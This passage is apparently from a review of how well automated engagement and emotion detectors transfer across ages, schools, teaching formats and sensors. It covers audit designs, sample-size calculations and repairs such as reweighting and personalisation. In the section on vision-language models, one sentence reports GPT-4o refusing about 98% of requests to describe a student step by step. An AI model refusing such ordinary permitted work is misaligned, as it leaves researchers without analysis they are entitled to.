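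Results on video were much worse. In one collection of children's spontaneous reactions, the models labelled 30% to 42% of clips correctly. Answering "happy" every time would have scored 34%. Children talk and move while they react, and Hallmen and colleagues think speech distorts the face more than the emotion does. A school considering such software should give these scores much more weight than the 96% on studio portraits.

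### Children at play

In 2026, MultiMediate added recordings of children in English-language play sessions. Two children, or a child and a robot, play freely around a touchscreen table for about 39 minutes. Funk and colleagues label task engagement and social engagement separately. Task engagement can be goal-oriented, aimless, adult-seeking or no play. Social engagement ranges from solitary play through watching, playing alongside and loosely joining in to full cooperation. A child absorbed in a drawing who ignores everybody else would be high on task engagement and low on social engagement, a difference that a single engagement score would hide.

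The scores are Cohen's kappas:

| Session and label | Organisers' baseline | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| Two children, social | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Two children, task | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Child and robot, social | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Child and robot, task | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.52 |

These scores don't show how well models trained on adults work for children. The organisers trained their baseline on the play sessions, and the competing teams had 32 labelled training sessions. A direct test would need the same labels for adults and children, but the adult recordings have only one continuous engagement rating. Researchers could label the adult conversations for task and social engagement, train a model on them and test it on the children.

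The child score of 0.52 and the adult score of 0.74 are also not evidence that children are harder to predict. Funk and colleagues call kappa and concordance correlation comparable because both run from −1 to 1, but the two measures treat errors differently. Ordinary kappa treats confusing cooperation with loosely joining in as seriously as confusing it with solitary play, while concordance correlation penalises small errors less than large ones. Kappa also depends on chance agreement, so a model that is right on 70% of frames has a kappa of 0.6 if chance agreement is 25%, but 0.4 if it is 50%. And the children's test counts only frames on which all the annotators agreed, which probably removes many of the hardest ones.

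The recordings also differ, because the organisers separated the speakers' voices in the adult conversations but not in the play sessions. Features computed from one child's voice can therefore include the other's. Features based on words gave the best average for pairs of children but were almost useless with the robot, because most children played with it in silence.

The competition gives one good reason to test on children separately. Of the four teams in the published ranking, the one with the best average on adults (0.74) had the worst average on children (0.22).

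### Older patients in online lessons

Older adults hardly appear in engagement data. Abedi, Safa and colleagues (2025), in *OPEN*, cite a review of 31 datasets from virtual learning, all but one of which covered young adults. Their own dataset has 11 heart patients aged 47 to 80, recorded at home during weekly group lessons on healthy living that a clinician gave by video call. It contains 35 hours of data, but one patient supplied nearly five and a half hours and another only 15 minutes. Ten of the 11 are white. (The participant table lists five women, while the text counts four.)

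Three annotators watched the videos without sound and marked the second at which a patient's behaviour or mood changed. A patient counted as not engaged if off-task or bored. Agreement on engagement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. The annotators rarely saw boredom, so the engagement label almost always matches the on-task label. Of 10,956 ten-second clips, 6,335 are on-task and 6,308 are engaged. A patient who looked at the screen while thinking about something else would normally count as engaged.

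Accuracy on ten-second clips reached 81% when the same patients appeared in the training and test data. It was 59% to 67% on patients the models had never seen, compared with 58% for always answering "engaged". Age may have little to do with this drop, because each model learned from only ten people, and accuracy for young students also falls when the models haven't seen them before.

Abedi and colleagues warn that software trained on young, healthy students may fail on older patients. This is plausible, but they didn't test any student-trained models. The researchers withheld OPEN's videos to protect privacy, so the university could try its detector on OPEN only if the detector works from facial and body measurements. Even then, a low score could come from age, illness, the live group lessons or the rule for labelling engagement.

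### How to run an age audit

The university should set its age bands before it sees any results. It can start with the bands in its enrolment records (under 26, 26 to 40 and over 40), but should split the last one if many students are over 55. For schoolchildren, bands of two or three years make more sense. The university should ask for ages rather than estimate them from faces, because the software that Gaya-Morey and colleagues used to estimate ages is off by about five years on average, which is enough to confuse a ten-year-old with a teenager. Each band also needs enough test participants that its result doesn't depend on one person, as the oldest group's result did in DIPSER.

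Raters need to know how people of the participants' age behave in that kind of lesson, so matching raters by age is not enough. Raters of all ages were 8 to 9 points less accurate on the FACES photographs of older people, so older raters had no advantage. *Synthetic vs Human Emotional Faces* (2024) found that young raters generally did better than middle-aged and older ones, and that the easiest age of face to judge varied with the emotion. Teachers of the relevant grade, or tutors who work with adult learners, are therefore a better choice than raters matched only by age. All raters should label clips from every age band, and participants should report their own engagement in words suited to their age.

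The tasks have to match as well. Suppose the detector has an AUROC of 0.80 for students under 26 who watch a recorded lecture and 0.68 for students over 40 in a live online lesson. The difference of 0.12 looks like a large age effect until both groups do both tasks:

| | Recorded lecture | Live lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Over 40 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

In this hypothetical case, the difference in age reduces performance by only 0.02 to 0.03, while the change of lesson reduces it by 0.09 to 0.10. Children can't always watch the same lecture as university students, since material that bores a 20-year-old may be too hard for a 12-year-old. The university can instead choose lectures on which the groups get similar quiz scores.

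The video processing should be identical for every age band. In Wang's study, including more of the area around each face lowered the RAF-DB models' accuracy on young adults by 26 to 44 points, far more than age did. Filtering clips by sharpness is also risky. A standard sharpness measure was 90% higher on older faces, apparently because it responded to wrinkles. The audit should count a clip as a failure if the software finds no face in it. One of the systems that Bryant and Howard tested gave no answer for 15% of the children's photographs.

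The university should collect clips in which students in each age group listen calmly and report that they are following, then compare how often the detector flags them as disengaged. If it flags 10% of these clips for students under 26 and 40% for those over 40, it may be mistaking older people's resting faces for disengagement.

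## Testing across schools and kinds of teaching

The webcam detector was trained on students who watched a recorded lecture alone. If it works for them, somebody at the university will probably want to use it in seminars, in laboratory classes or at a partner school. The students there may be the same age and from the same country, but they do different things in class.

### One behaviour, several meanings

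Suppose a student looks down for most of a ten-second clip. Suppose also that students are disengaged in 20% of the clips from each kind of class, but they look down for different reasons.

| Kind of class | Disengaged clips with head down | Engaged clips with head down | Share of head-down clips that show disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lecture, nothing to write | 40% | 5% | 67% |
| Live lecture with note-taking | 40% | 30% | 25% |
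| Problem class on paper | 30% | 70% | 10% |

Looking down is strong evidence of disengagement in the recorded lecture. In the live lecture it is weak evidence, since 25% is barely above the overall rate, and in the problem class it is evidence of engagement. This difference is the concept shift described earlier, so more training clips from recorded lectures won't fix it.

The meaning of other behaviours also depends on the kind of teaching. Talking to a neighbour is often a distraction in a lecture, but a group project consists mostly of such talk. A student who walks out of the camera's view has left a webcam lesson, but in a laboratory class may be fetching equipment. In a tutoring program, the evidence of engagement is often how quickly students answer. *The Faces of Engagement*, by Whitehill, Serpell and colleagues, describes engagement tracing, which treats very fast answers, or chance-level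 scores on easy questions, as signs that a student is guessing. Slow answers are harder to interpret because the student may be working on paper, waiting for the teacher or looking at a phone.

Labelling rules can tie a dataset to one kind of teaching. Whitehill and colleagues filmed undergraduates playing memory and reasoning games on an iPad, and told labellers to give the lowest engagement rating whenever a student looked around the room or at another person. The rule made sense because the iPad was the student's only task. Even so, when one student turned to listen to the experimenter for several seconds, a labeller rated him as not engaged from single frames, but as highly engaged after watching the whole clip. In a group project, the written rule would give the lowest rating to students who turn to listen to each other.

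Some students also looked down at the bottom of the iPad screen, and in single frames the labeller could hardly tell this from looking at their laps or closing their eyes. Such moments were rare enough to average out over a clip, but they would be too common for that if students had notebooks on their desks.

### Software logs in three kinds of school

Detectors based on software logs need no camera. Nasiar and colleagues' study of a maths program, described earlier for its student-chosen identities, used a common method. Trained observers watched students one at a time in class and recorded whether each seemed bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating. The researchers matched each record to the student's log and calculated 157 features, such as the number of errors and attempts, mostly from the preceding 20 seconds. They then trained a model to predict the observer's label from those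 features. For students not in the training data, they report AUROCs of 0.65 for confusion, 0.66 for concentration, 0.68 for boredom and 0.74 for frustration.

Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, tested whether detectors of this kind work in other schools. They built models of the same four states from the logs of urban, suburban and rural pupils in the north-eastern United States who used ASSISTments, a maths program for middle schools. Models trained mostly on one group did not generalise to the others, though they transferred better between urban and suburban pupils than to or from rural pupils.

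Models trained on all three populations worked better for those pupils than models trained on one. They still fell short of what Ocumpaugh and colleagues call population validity, which means working for every subgroup of the population in which a model is used. The gain could come from more training data or from more varied data, since pooling usually provides both. A researcher can separate the two effects by also training a model on a random sample of the pooled data that is the size of one group.

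All these pupils used the same program in the same region, so a detector can fail even within one country. The logs don't show why it fails. Rural pupils may feel or behave differently, but a slow internet connection would also lengthen every pause in the log, and a teacher who lets pupils help each other would change how often they ask the program for hints. A supplier that has tested its detector only in city schools therefore has little evidence about how well it works in rural ones, even if the pupils are the same age and follow the same curriculum.

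### A much larger study with the opposite result

In *Generalizability of Sensor-Free Affect Detection Models in a Longitudinal Dataset*, Jensen, Hutt and D'Mello (2019) used data from 69,174 students who worked on an online maths platform over a school year. They grouped the students by how they used the platform and by demographic features, trained a model on each group and tested it on the others. The models performed about as well on other groups as on their own. A model trained on one group did only slightly better on that group than a model trained on all the students.

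The data came from Algebra Nation, a platform that Hutt, Grafsgaard and D'Mello (2019) had used in *Time to Scale* to build detectors for 18 emotional states. Their detectors also generalized to 28,458 geometry students on the same platform.

| | Ocumpaugh and colleagues | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Urban, suburban and rural pupils | Clusters by platform use and demographics |
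| Source of labels | Observers in the classroom | Students' own ratings |
| Information from the logs | Detailed actions in a tutoring program | Generic actions, such as watching a video |
| Transfer between groups | Poor, especially for rural pupils | About as good as within a group |
| Model trained on everyone | Better than a single group's model, but uneven | Slightly worse than each group's own model |

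### What could explain the difference

Small sample size is one possible reason models fail elsewhere, since a model trained on a few hundred records may learn accidents of the sample. In simulations, Jensen and colleagues found that training sets smaller than 1,500 gave unstable models, which made it hard to interpret how well they transferred. Classroom observers struggle to collect that many records. Nasiar and colleagues' observers made about 830 records of 163 students, or roughly five per student. At that rate, collecting 1,500 records for each of three kinds of school would require observing about 900 students. The threshold may differ for observers' labels, since a careful observer's label may carry more information than a quick self-rating.

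Urban and rural pupils also attend different schools, so their teachers, computers and timetables differ as well as their neighbourhoods. A cluster of Algebra Nation users, by contrast, can include students from many schools, and classmates can belong to different clusters, so differences between schools may largely average out. If they do, Jensen and colleagues' result would show that a model trained on heavy users works for light users, but not that a model trained in one school works in another.

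Detectors trained on self-reports could transfer to other schools better or worse than those trained on observations. *Says Who?* (2024) compared repeated self-reports with classroom observations of middle-school students and found that detectors trained on the two kinds of label capture different things. Observers have to interpret behaviour, and a silent student may look bored in a talkative class but attentive in a quiet one. Self-ratings avoid that problem, but students in different schools may use the word "bored" differently.

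The type of information in the logs probably also favours Algebra Nation. Hutt and colleagues chose generic actions so that their detectors would depend less on one subject or system. Watching a video is much the same act everywhere, whereas the number of hints a pupil requests in 20 seconds depends more on the exercise and on what the teacher has said about hints.

The Algebra Nation detectors may have performed similarly across groups because they had little accuracy to lose. Hutt and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.08 to 0.34 between predicted and reported states, so even the best detector accounted for only about 12% of the variation in students' ranks (0.34 squared). A weak model may rely on a few broad patterns that hold for nearly everyone, such as students feeling happier when their quizzes go well. Equal performance across groups is welcome, but at this level of accuracy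 it doesn't justify decisions about individual students.

The two studies alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. Researchers could partly answer the question by regrouping the students in the Algebra Nation records into urban, suburban and rural schools, then repeating the transfer tests with training sets of several hundred, several thousand and tens of thousands. If transfer failed only with the small sets, sample size would be the likely cause. If it failed at every size, the original clusters had probably hidden differences between schools. For now, a school that buys a log-based detector should give more weight to Ocumpaugh and colleagues' warning, because the detector has to work for that school's pupils, not just on average across many schools.

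### Webcams at two universities

Whitehill and colleagues trained their video detectors on 26 African American students at a historically Black university in the southern United States, then tested the detectors on eight Asian American or white students at a university in California. Students and researchers from both universities labelled the recordings, which makes it less likely that a difference in performance comes from having separate teams of labellers.

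The researchers compared how well three methods distinguished each of four engagement levels from the other three. The scores below are averages over those four tasks, for students who were not in the training data.

| Method | AUROC, first university | AUROC, second university | Kappa, first university | Kappa, second university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and wrinkle filters (SVM with Gabor features) | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
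| Light and dark regions (boosted box filters) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Facial movements and head position (CERT software) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The three methods performed almost equally at the first university, with the box filters slightly ahead by kappa, but the box filters were clearly the worst at the second. A team that had tested only at the first university could easily have chosen the method that transferred worst. Training on more faces didn't guarantee good transfer either. The CERT software was trained on hundreds to thousands of people, depending on the facial movement, yet its performance dropped more than the Gabor method's. Whitehill and colleagues suggest that its head-position measurements reflected something particular to the first group. With eight test students, however, the order of the three methods could change in another sample.

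The Gabor method lost only 0.04, but its mistakes became much more troublesome. When the researchers turned its output into a single rating from 1 to 4, the rating's kappa fell from 0.42 to 0.23. Among frames that people had rated 3 or 4 (engaged or very engaged), the detector gave a 1 to about 3% at the first university and 14% at the second. The precision of a rating of 1, calculated from the published error rates and the frequency of each level, fell from about 42% to 17%, although the two lowest levels were almost equally common at both universities (16% and 14% of frames). If a tutor received an alert for every 1, about five out of six alerts at the second university would be wrong.

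Whitehill and colleagues present this as a test on students of a different race, but the universities were also in different regions, and some game settings, such as how fast cards appeared, had changed. Six of the 26 students at the first university had a trainer beside them, while all eight at the second played alone. The researchers also did not train a detector at the second university, so they cannot rule out that the recordings there were simply harder to classify.

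### Cameras in real classrooms

Students in laboratory studies are usually willing to work. Whitehill and colleagues rarely found long periods of disengagement in their videos, and point out that some students in ordinary classrooms are disengaged for days or months. A detector trained on brief lapses may not recognise a pupil who has given up on the subject but sits quietly and faces the front.

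Sümer, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Engagement Analysis from Facial Videos in the Classroom*, recorded secondary-school lessons over a month and a half and continuously labelled the engagement of 15 pupils. On pupils who were not in the training data, their best models reached AUROCs of 0.62 in grade 8 and 0.72 in grade 12. Features from a network trained on head position worked better than features from one trained on facial expressions. That may limit transfer to other classrooms, because the direction an attentive pupil faces depends on the seat, the position of the board and whether the teacher walks around.

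With 15 pupils across two grades, the gap of 0.10 could come from a few individuals, the lessons or the rooms, so it is weak evidence about age. The rating method may also suit older pupils better, since researchers had validated it in university seminars. It does allow for different kinds of class, because it combines a judgement of whether the student is on task with a scheme that separates passive, active, constructive and interactive learning. A rater can therefore count taking part in a discussion as engagement, as well as watching the teacher.

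Some earlier classroom studies have higher scores, but these may be hard to reproduce, and study design helps explain them. Sümer and colleagues review one by Thomas and Jayagopi in which ten students watched motivational videos and a model reached an AUROC of 0.83. Observers had labelled engagement by whether a student looked towards the screen, talked to a neighbour or looked elsewhere. The model's inputs included head position and gaze direction, so they largely measured the same behaviour that the observers had labelled. A student who listened while taking notes could be labelled disengaged, and the model would score well for predicting that label.

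Another system in the review, by Fujii and colleagues, detected only whether students' heads were up or down. It was right about 90% of the time on half an hour of video of five students. Detecting head position is evidently easier than interpreting it. A lecturer who sees that 60% of heads are down still has to know what the students are supposed to be doing.

Classroom cameras also sometimes fail to track students. Zaletelj and Košir used depth-sensing cameras to classify three levels of attention in 18 students with 75% accuracy, but they discarded nearly a fifth of their data because the sensor couldn't track the face or body. If tracking fails mostly when students turn away or lean on the desk, the missing clips will include many that show disengaged students. An audit should report how often the system makes no prediction in each kind of class.

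Testing on a different day seems to reduce accuracy less than a change of people or place. In *Using video to automatically detect learner affect in computer-enabled classrooms*, Bosch, D'Mello and colleagues (2016) filmed up to 30 pupils at once as they played an educational game in a school computer laboratory. Accuracy fell by less than 2% when the researchers tested their models on other days or at other times of day. Results varied more across ethnic groups and between girls and boys, which the researchers attribute to differences in how often each group showed the emotions. The tests on other days used the same game and room, so they can't show how well the models would work in a history lesson.

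### Body signals across 19 datasets

A wristband works without a view of the student's face, but the signals it records also change with movement, temperature and effort. *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 public datasets of skin conductance and blood pulse, and converted all their labels into yes-or-no answers to two questions: whether a person was highly aroused, and whether the feeling was positive. It then tested how well models transfer when the setting, device or source of the labels changes.

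| Factor | Training data | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Daily life | Laboratory | 0.79 |
| Setting | Daily life | Set activities, such as job interviews or exercise | 0.78 |
| Device | Laboratory equipment | Custom wearables | 0.81 |
| Device | Laboratory equipment | Empatica E4 wristband | 0.73 |
| Label source | Experts | Self-reports | 0.76 |
| Label source | Experts | Intended effect of the task | 0.72 |

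Singh, Gupta and colleagues conclude that models trained on data from daily life generalise well. Their scores are hard to judge without knowing what guessing would achieve. A program that always predicts "yes" has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p) for the "yes" class, where p is the share of cases where "yes" is correct. If p is 65%, the F1 is 1.30 / 1.65 = 0.79. Averaging F1 over both classes would give the same program a lower score, so readers need the averaging method and the label frequencies beside every score.

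The factors also overlap. The four datasets collected only in daily life all use self-reports, while seven of the 19 datasets come from laboratories or set activities and take their labels from the task. When a model is trained on daily-life data and tested on laboratory data, the kind of label therefore often changes too. The only dataset with expert labels covers 38 people in digital job interviews, recorded with a device that no other dataset used. A score for "expert labels" therefore also reflects that group of people, task and device.

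Teaching makes up a small part of the collection. One dataset followed 44 people for 13 weeks at a university. The other daily-life datasets include data from nurses under stress at work and from people with alcohol use disorders who kept a diary. Good transfer from these datasets to a laboratory doesn't show that a model can recognise boredom in a chemistry class from wristband data.

The researchers rescaled each participant's features using that person's own minimum and maximum. This removes some of the differences between bodies, but a school could do the same only after recording each new student for long enough. A test that simulates the first lesson should use only the data available at that point.

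### Changing one factor at a time

To find out why a detector fails, the university can start from its home test and change one condition, leaving the rest alone. Its home test uses a recorded lecture, laptop webcams, its own students and observers' labels. In each new condition it should also train a second detector on local data, with the same number of students as the first. These are hypothetical AUROCs, all for students in neither training set:

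| Test condition | What changed | Home detector | Detector trained in that condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home test | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recorded lecture at a second university | Institution | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Live lecture at home | Kind of teaching | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Recorded lecture at home, filmed from the front of the room | Camera | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Recorded lecture at home, students' own ratings | Label source | 0.62 | 0.64 |
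| Live lecture at the second university | Institution and kind of teaching | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The home detector's score drops by 0.14 in the live lecture, and local training recovers 0.10 of that, so students' behaviour there seems to carry useful information that the detector misreads. With the room camera, the score drops by 0.09 and local training recovers only 0.01. The camera is probably too far away to capture enough of the face, so more recordings from it would not be worth collecting. Neither detector predicts students' own ratings well, which suggests that faces reveal little about the engagement these students report.

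Some of these comparisons need no extra participants. The team can film the same lesson with both cameras at once, and collect observers' labels and self-reports for the same clips. To compare teaching methods, the same students should attend a recorded and a live lecture, half in each order, so that tiredness or practice doesn't favour one format. Anyone in a test set must be kept out of the training data for every condition.

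Researchers could try part of this on existing data. DIPSER's class activities took place in one room with the same cameras, so a team could train a model on some activities and test it on others, using different students in each set.

One live lecture or one school is too few, because the result could depend on the particular lecturer, topic or school. If errors tend to be similar within a school, the design effect from the earlier sample-size calculation applies to schools as well as to clips. Suppose the university tests 200 pupils, and errors within a school have a correlation of 0.1. With 50 pupils in each of four schools, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the sample is equivalent to about 34 independent pupils. With ten pupils in each of 20 schools, the design effect is 1.9, and the sample is equivalent to about 105. Confidence intervals for a comparison between schools should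 come from resampling whole schools.

Changing one factor at a time can still miss problems that appear only in combination. In the example, switching to the second university lowers the AUROC by 0.03 and switching to a live lecture lowers it by 0.14. Together, the two changes might be expected to reduce it to 0.63, but it falls to 0.58. Perhaps lecturers at the second university hand out printed exercises, so students there look down far more than students in live lectures at the home university. The university should therefore also test the exact combination in which it plans to use the detector.

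## Repairing a narrow dataset or model

Once tests have shown where the webcam detector fails, the university can record more people, change how much each existing recording counts in training, train the model differently, adapt it to each student, switch to a large pretrained model, or use the detector only for the students it works for. New recordings can fix the widest range of faults, and most of the cheaper repairs need some too.

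| Repair | What it can fix | What it needs from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings | Missing groups, places and behaviours | Participants and labels |
| Weights and balanced sampling | Unequal shares of groups already recorded; a changed rate of disengagement | Head counts, or an estimate of the new rate |
| Training methods | Some reliance on gender, equipment or annotation style | Usually some labelled recordings |
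| Personalisation | Stable differences between individuals | Labelled data from every user |
| Large pretrained models | A shortage of training data | Labelled test data |
| A narrower claim | Use on people nobody has tested | Nothing |

### More people or more places

The cheapest useful recordings to add are of the university's own students. All 40 recruits are under 26, but 45% of the university's online students are older, and it can recruit some of them without a second site. But the university can't learn how much the detector's accuracy varies between institutions from its own students, however many it recruits.

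Suppose accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.05 between institutions, and of 0.20 between students at the same institution. If a team tests n students at each of S randomly chosen institutions, the variance of its estimate of average accuracy is

0.05² / S + 0.20² / (S × n).

Extra students reduce only the second term. The standard error is the square root of the total:

| Institutions | Students at each | Standard error |
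|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.051 |
| 1 | No limit | 0.050 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.019 |

Forty students spread over four universities give a better estimate than any number of students at one. A team with data from a single university also cannot estimate the standard deviation between universities, which is 0.05 here. With 400 students, it would calculate a standard error of 0.20 / √400 = 0.010, and its interval would be about five times too narrow for a claim about universities in general.

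Sites cost more than students, so the best design depends on prices. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of students per site is

√((cost of a site / cost of a student) × (0.20² / 0.05²)).

If setting up a site costs $4,000 and each student costs $40, the best number of students per site is √(100 × 16) = 40. A budget of $28,000 then pays for 40 students at each of five universities, with a standard error of 0.026, or for 600 students at one, with a standard error of 0.051. The standard deviations between universities and among students within a university are both guesses, and a pilot at three or four universities would give only a rough estimate of the first.

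Adding more sites also makes the training data more varied, but this doesn't always help. In the eight-country mood study, training on data from seven countries gave no clear benefit for unseen students in the eighth.

### Changing how much each recording counts

Reweighting makes some people count for more in training or in a test score. The usual weight is a group's share of the target population divided by its share of the dataset. Students over 40 make up 15% of the target population but none of the university's dataset, so their weight would be 0.15 / 0, which is undefined.

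Weights also work badly for a tiny group. Suppose the university had instead recruited 36 students under 26 and four aged 26 to 40. The younger students would get a weight of 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.61 and the older ones 0.30 / 0.10 = 3. If results vary about equally in both groups, the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 34² / 49.4 ≈ 23,

so the weighted average is only as precise as one from 23 students. With 39 younger students and one older one, the older student's weight would be 12 and the effective sample size about 7. That student's glasses or bad webcam could then decide the result for everyone aged 26 to 40.

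When only the rate of disengagement has changed, the team can correct the detector's probabilities without retraining. It multiplies the odds of disengagement by the new base odds divided by the old. If the rate falls from 20% to 5%, the base odds fall from 0.25 to 0.053, a factor of 0.21. A clip with a probability of 0.60 has odds of 1.5, which the correction reduces to 0.32, or a probability of 0.24. If tutors get an alert at 0.5, this clip no longer triggers one. The correction assumes that the original probabilities were accurate and that the team has a decent estimate of the new rate, and it does not address concept shift.

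Balanced sampling repeats examples from small groups during training. Cock and colleagues tried it on the educational game in which their model missed more of the boys who needed help than of the girls. The groups were already similar in size, but 58% of the students who needed help came from one school. When the researchers balanced every combination of gender, school and need for help, the gap in the rate of missed students fell from 0.17 to 0.08 between genders and from 0.16 to 0.05 between schools, and overall performance hardly changed. Balancing only school and need eliminated the school gap but left a gender gap of 0.14.

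Balancing groups within each label makes sense, since *Biased Heritage* found that associations between groups and labels affected models more than unequal group shares did. But Cock and colleagues tried several versions of oversampling and reported the most successful one, so part of the improvement may be luck. They also avoided oversampling groups of fewer than ten, because repeatedly copying the same few people adds noise. The training data included students from both schools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repair would work at a third.

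### Training a model not to use gender

*Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* presents a method meant to stop a model from using gender to predict engagement on DAiSEE, where women have higher engagement labels than men on average.

The researchers began with a network, already trained on everyday photographs, that turns a video frame into a list of features. They added a branch that guesses gender from those features, trained it on more than 38,000 photographs from another dataset, and froze it. This branch was right for 81% of DAiSEE's validation data, while a gender classifier trained on DAiSEE itself managed only about 60%. They then added a second branch for engagement and trained it to minimise

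engagement loss + λ × overlap.

The overlap is large when the first layers of the two branches have similar weights, so training penalizes the engagement branch for relying on the features that reveal gender. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

Without the penalty, the model gave its top rating to 23% of men and 43% of women. With it, the distributions of ratings for men and women were almost identical. The headline result is a rise in the correlation between these distributions from 0.897 to 0.999, but this correlation compares just four numbers for men with four for women, and it was already near 0.9 when the top ratings differed by 20 percentage points. It also doesn't measure whether the ratings are right, so a model that gave everybody the same rating would score 1.

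Other scores got worse. F1 for very highly engaged women fell from 0.50 to 0.37, while the men's score stayed just under 0.3, so the gap narrowed mostly because the model did worse on women. Accuracy was 54.9% without the penalty and 54.5% with it, then dropped with further training to 48%, slightly below the 49% that always answering "high" would score.

Whether that is a failure depends on whether the labels are accurate. A fairer model should disagree with the labels if annotators overrated women, but equal predictions add error if the women really were more engaged. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which is true, and DAiSEE has no self-reports that could help. They tested the method only on DAiSEE, not on people from a new institution. As with the fairness penalty that failed on DIPSER's test students, a university would have to check the method on people whose data wasn't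 used to choose λ or the stopping point.

### Telling the model which dataset a recording comes from

Researchers can tell the model which collection a recording came from, instead of hiding the differences between collections. DAPA, the 2025 MultiMediate winner from *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention*, gives each collection its own list of numbers, called a domain prompt. The numbers start out random. During training, DAPA places the matching prompt in front of each recording's features and adjusts the prompts along with the rest of the model. This lets the model learn each collection's rating style.

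The prompts added only a little on validation data. The full system reached a concordance of 0.72 on the Japanese validation sessions but only 0.58 on the test sessions. The paper reports a gain of 0.45 over the organisers' baseline on that test set, but that baseline was trained only on European recordings. The same kind of model reached 0.30 after training on Japanese recordings, which reduces DAPA's gain to 0.28.

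DAPA's tests included new people, but hardly any from a truly new institution. The German group discussions come closest, but teams had access to labelled sessions from that collection too. According to the paper, DAPA needs retraining for an unseen domain. A partner university might be able to learn a new prompt from a few labelled sessions and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This would take little work and is worth testing.

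### Pre-training on several brain-signal datasets

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant of the three tests in *Multi-dataset Joint Pre-training of Emotional EEG Enables Generalizable Affective Computing*, because they held out whole datasets. They used six collections of brain-wave recordings from people watching emotional videos, training on five at a time and testing on the sixth.

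They first converted all the recordings to a common layout of 60 electrodes. They then trained an encoder to summarise the signals without emotion labels. They trained it to produce similar summaries for two people at the same moment of the same video, and different summaries for people watching different videos. They also trained it to make the covariances, which measure how signals from different electrodes rise and fall together, similar across people and datasets. Finally, they froze the encoder, trained a small classifier on labelled data from a quarter of the people in the sixth dataset, and tested it on the others.

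Average accuracy over the six datasets was 56.2%, compared with 54.5% for the best of three general-purpose brain-wave models. Training on more datasets improved accuracy. With SEED-V held out, accuracy was 8.6 points higher after training on all five other datasets than after training on the best single one.

Four of the six datasets belong to the SEED series and were recorded with the same system, so holding out one of them leaves three similar datasets in training. FACED and DEAP are harder tests. Accuracy on FACED's nine emotions was 23.5%, compared with 11% for guessing. Accuracy on DEAP was 71.7%, slightly below the best competing method, and varied by about ten points depending on which people supplied the training labels.

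The people in the test set also watched the same videos as the people whose data trained the classifier. In SEED and FACED, a model could therefore succeed by recognising the video, which the encoder's first training aim rewards. When the researchers removed that aim, accuracy on SEED-V fell from 65.0% to 30.5%, below the 45.6% of a simple baseline. Shared reactions to a video may still be a good guide to emotion. Testing on unseen videos, as Xu and Plataniotis did, would show how much of the accuracy remains.

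Zhang and colleagues also report "zero-shot" results, for which they trained no classifier. The method assigns each sample the label of the most similar sample in the new dataset. It therefore still requires labels from that dataset, and a partner university with only unlabelled recordings couldn't use it to name an emotion. The most similar sample can also come from the same person.

### Adapting the model to each student

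Personalisation adjusts the model using some of a student's own data. It can correct for a habitually blank expression or an odd camera angle. Several of the brain-wave methods that Zhang and colleagues review need this step for every new user.

Adapting a detector to each student takes up the student's time. Suppose the detector needs 20 examples of a student's disengagement, and a pop-up asks for a rating once a minute. A student who is disengaged 20% of the time has to answer about 100 questions, which means an hour and 40 minutes of interrupted lectures. One who is disengaged 5% of the time has to answer about 400. Students who ignore the pop-ups get a poorly adapted model, and they may well be the ones the university most wants to reach.

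The mood models described earlier were close to chance for unseen students but scored well once they were given half of each student's reports. A personalised score can be high even if the sensors contribute nothing. Suppose half the students are disengaged in 10% of their clips and the other half in 70%. A program that always repeats each student's usual label, without looking at the video, is right 80% of the time. If it outputs each student's usual rate of disengagement as a score, its AUROC over all the clips is 0.81. Yet it can't distinguish any student's engaged clips from their disengaged ones, which is the detector's purpose.

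The university should therefore compare a personalised model with this program, calculating AUROC separately for each student. It should also publish the score for a student's first lecture, before any adaptation, because every new user starts there. A simpler kind of calibration might be enough for some faults. Recording a minute of each student's resting face requires no ratings, and could make models less likely to misclassify older people's neutral faces as sad or angry.

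### Large pretrained models

A vision-language model learns from huge numbers of images and texts and can answer questions about a picture. A university with no training data of its own could give it a clip and ask how engaged the student looks. The published results for individual students are poor, though most come from models much weaker than the best now available.

*Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (Goyal, Shah and Rao, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and CLIP, on single frames from 300 DAiSEE clips. Weighted kappa never exceeded about 0.10. The best accuracy was 39.0%, compared with 35.3% for always answering "engaged". The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model, with one model's accuracy ranging from 5.3% to 39.0% on the same frames. GPT-4o refused about 98% of the requests for a step-by-step description of the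 student. In a plot, CLIP's internal representations of the frames clustered by person, with all the engagement levels mixed in each cluster.

The models did much better on photographs of whole classrooms, with kappas of about 0.60 for CLIP and 0.58 for GPT-4o. But those photographs were labeled by a fixed rule based on visible actions. A bowed head or a phone counted as disengaged, and a raised hand counted as highly engaged. GPT-4o's best prompt listed the same actions, so the result shows that it can spot a phone or a raised hand. The rule could also mislabel students who bow their heads to work on paper.

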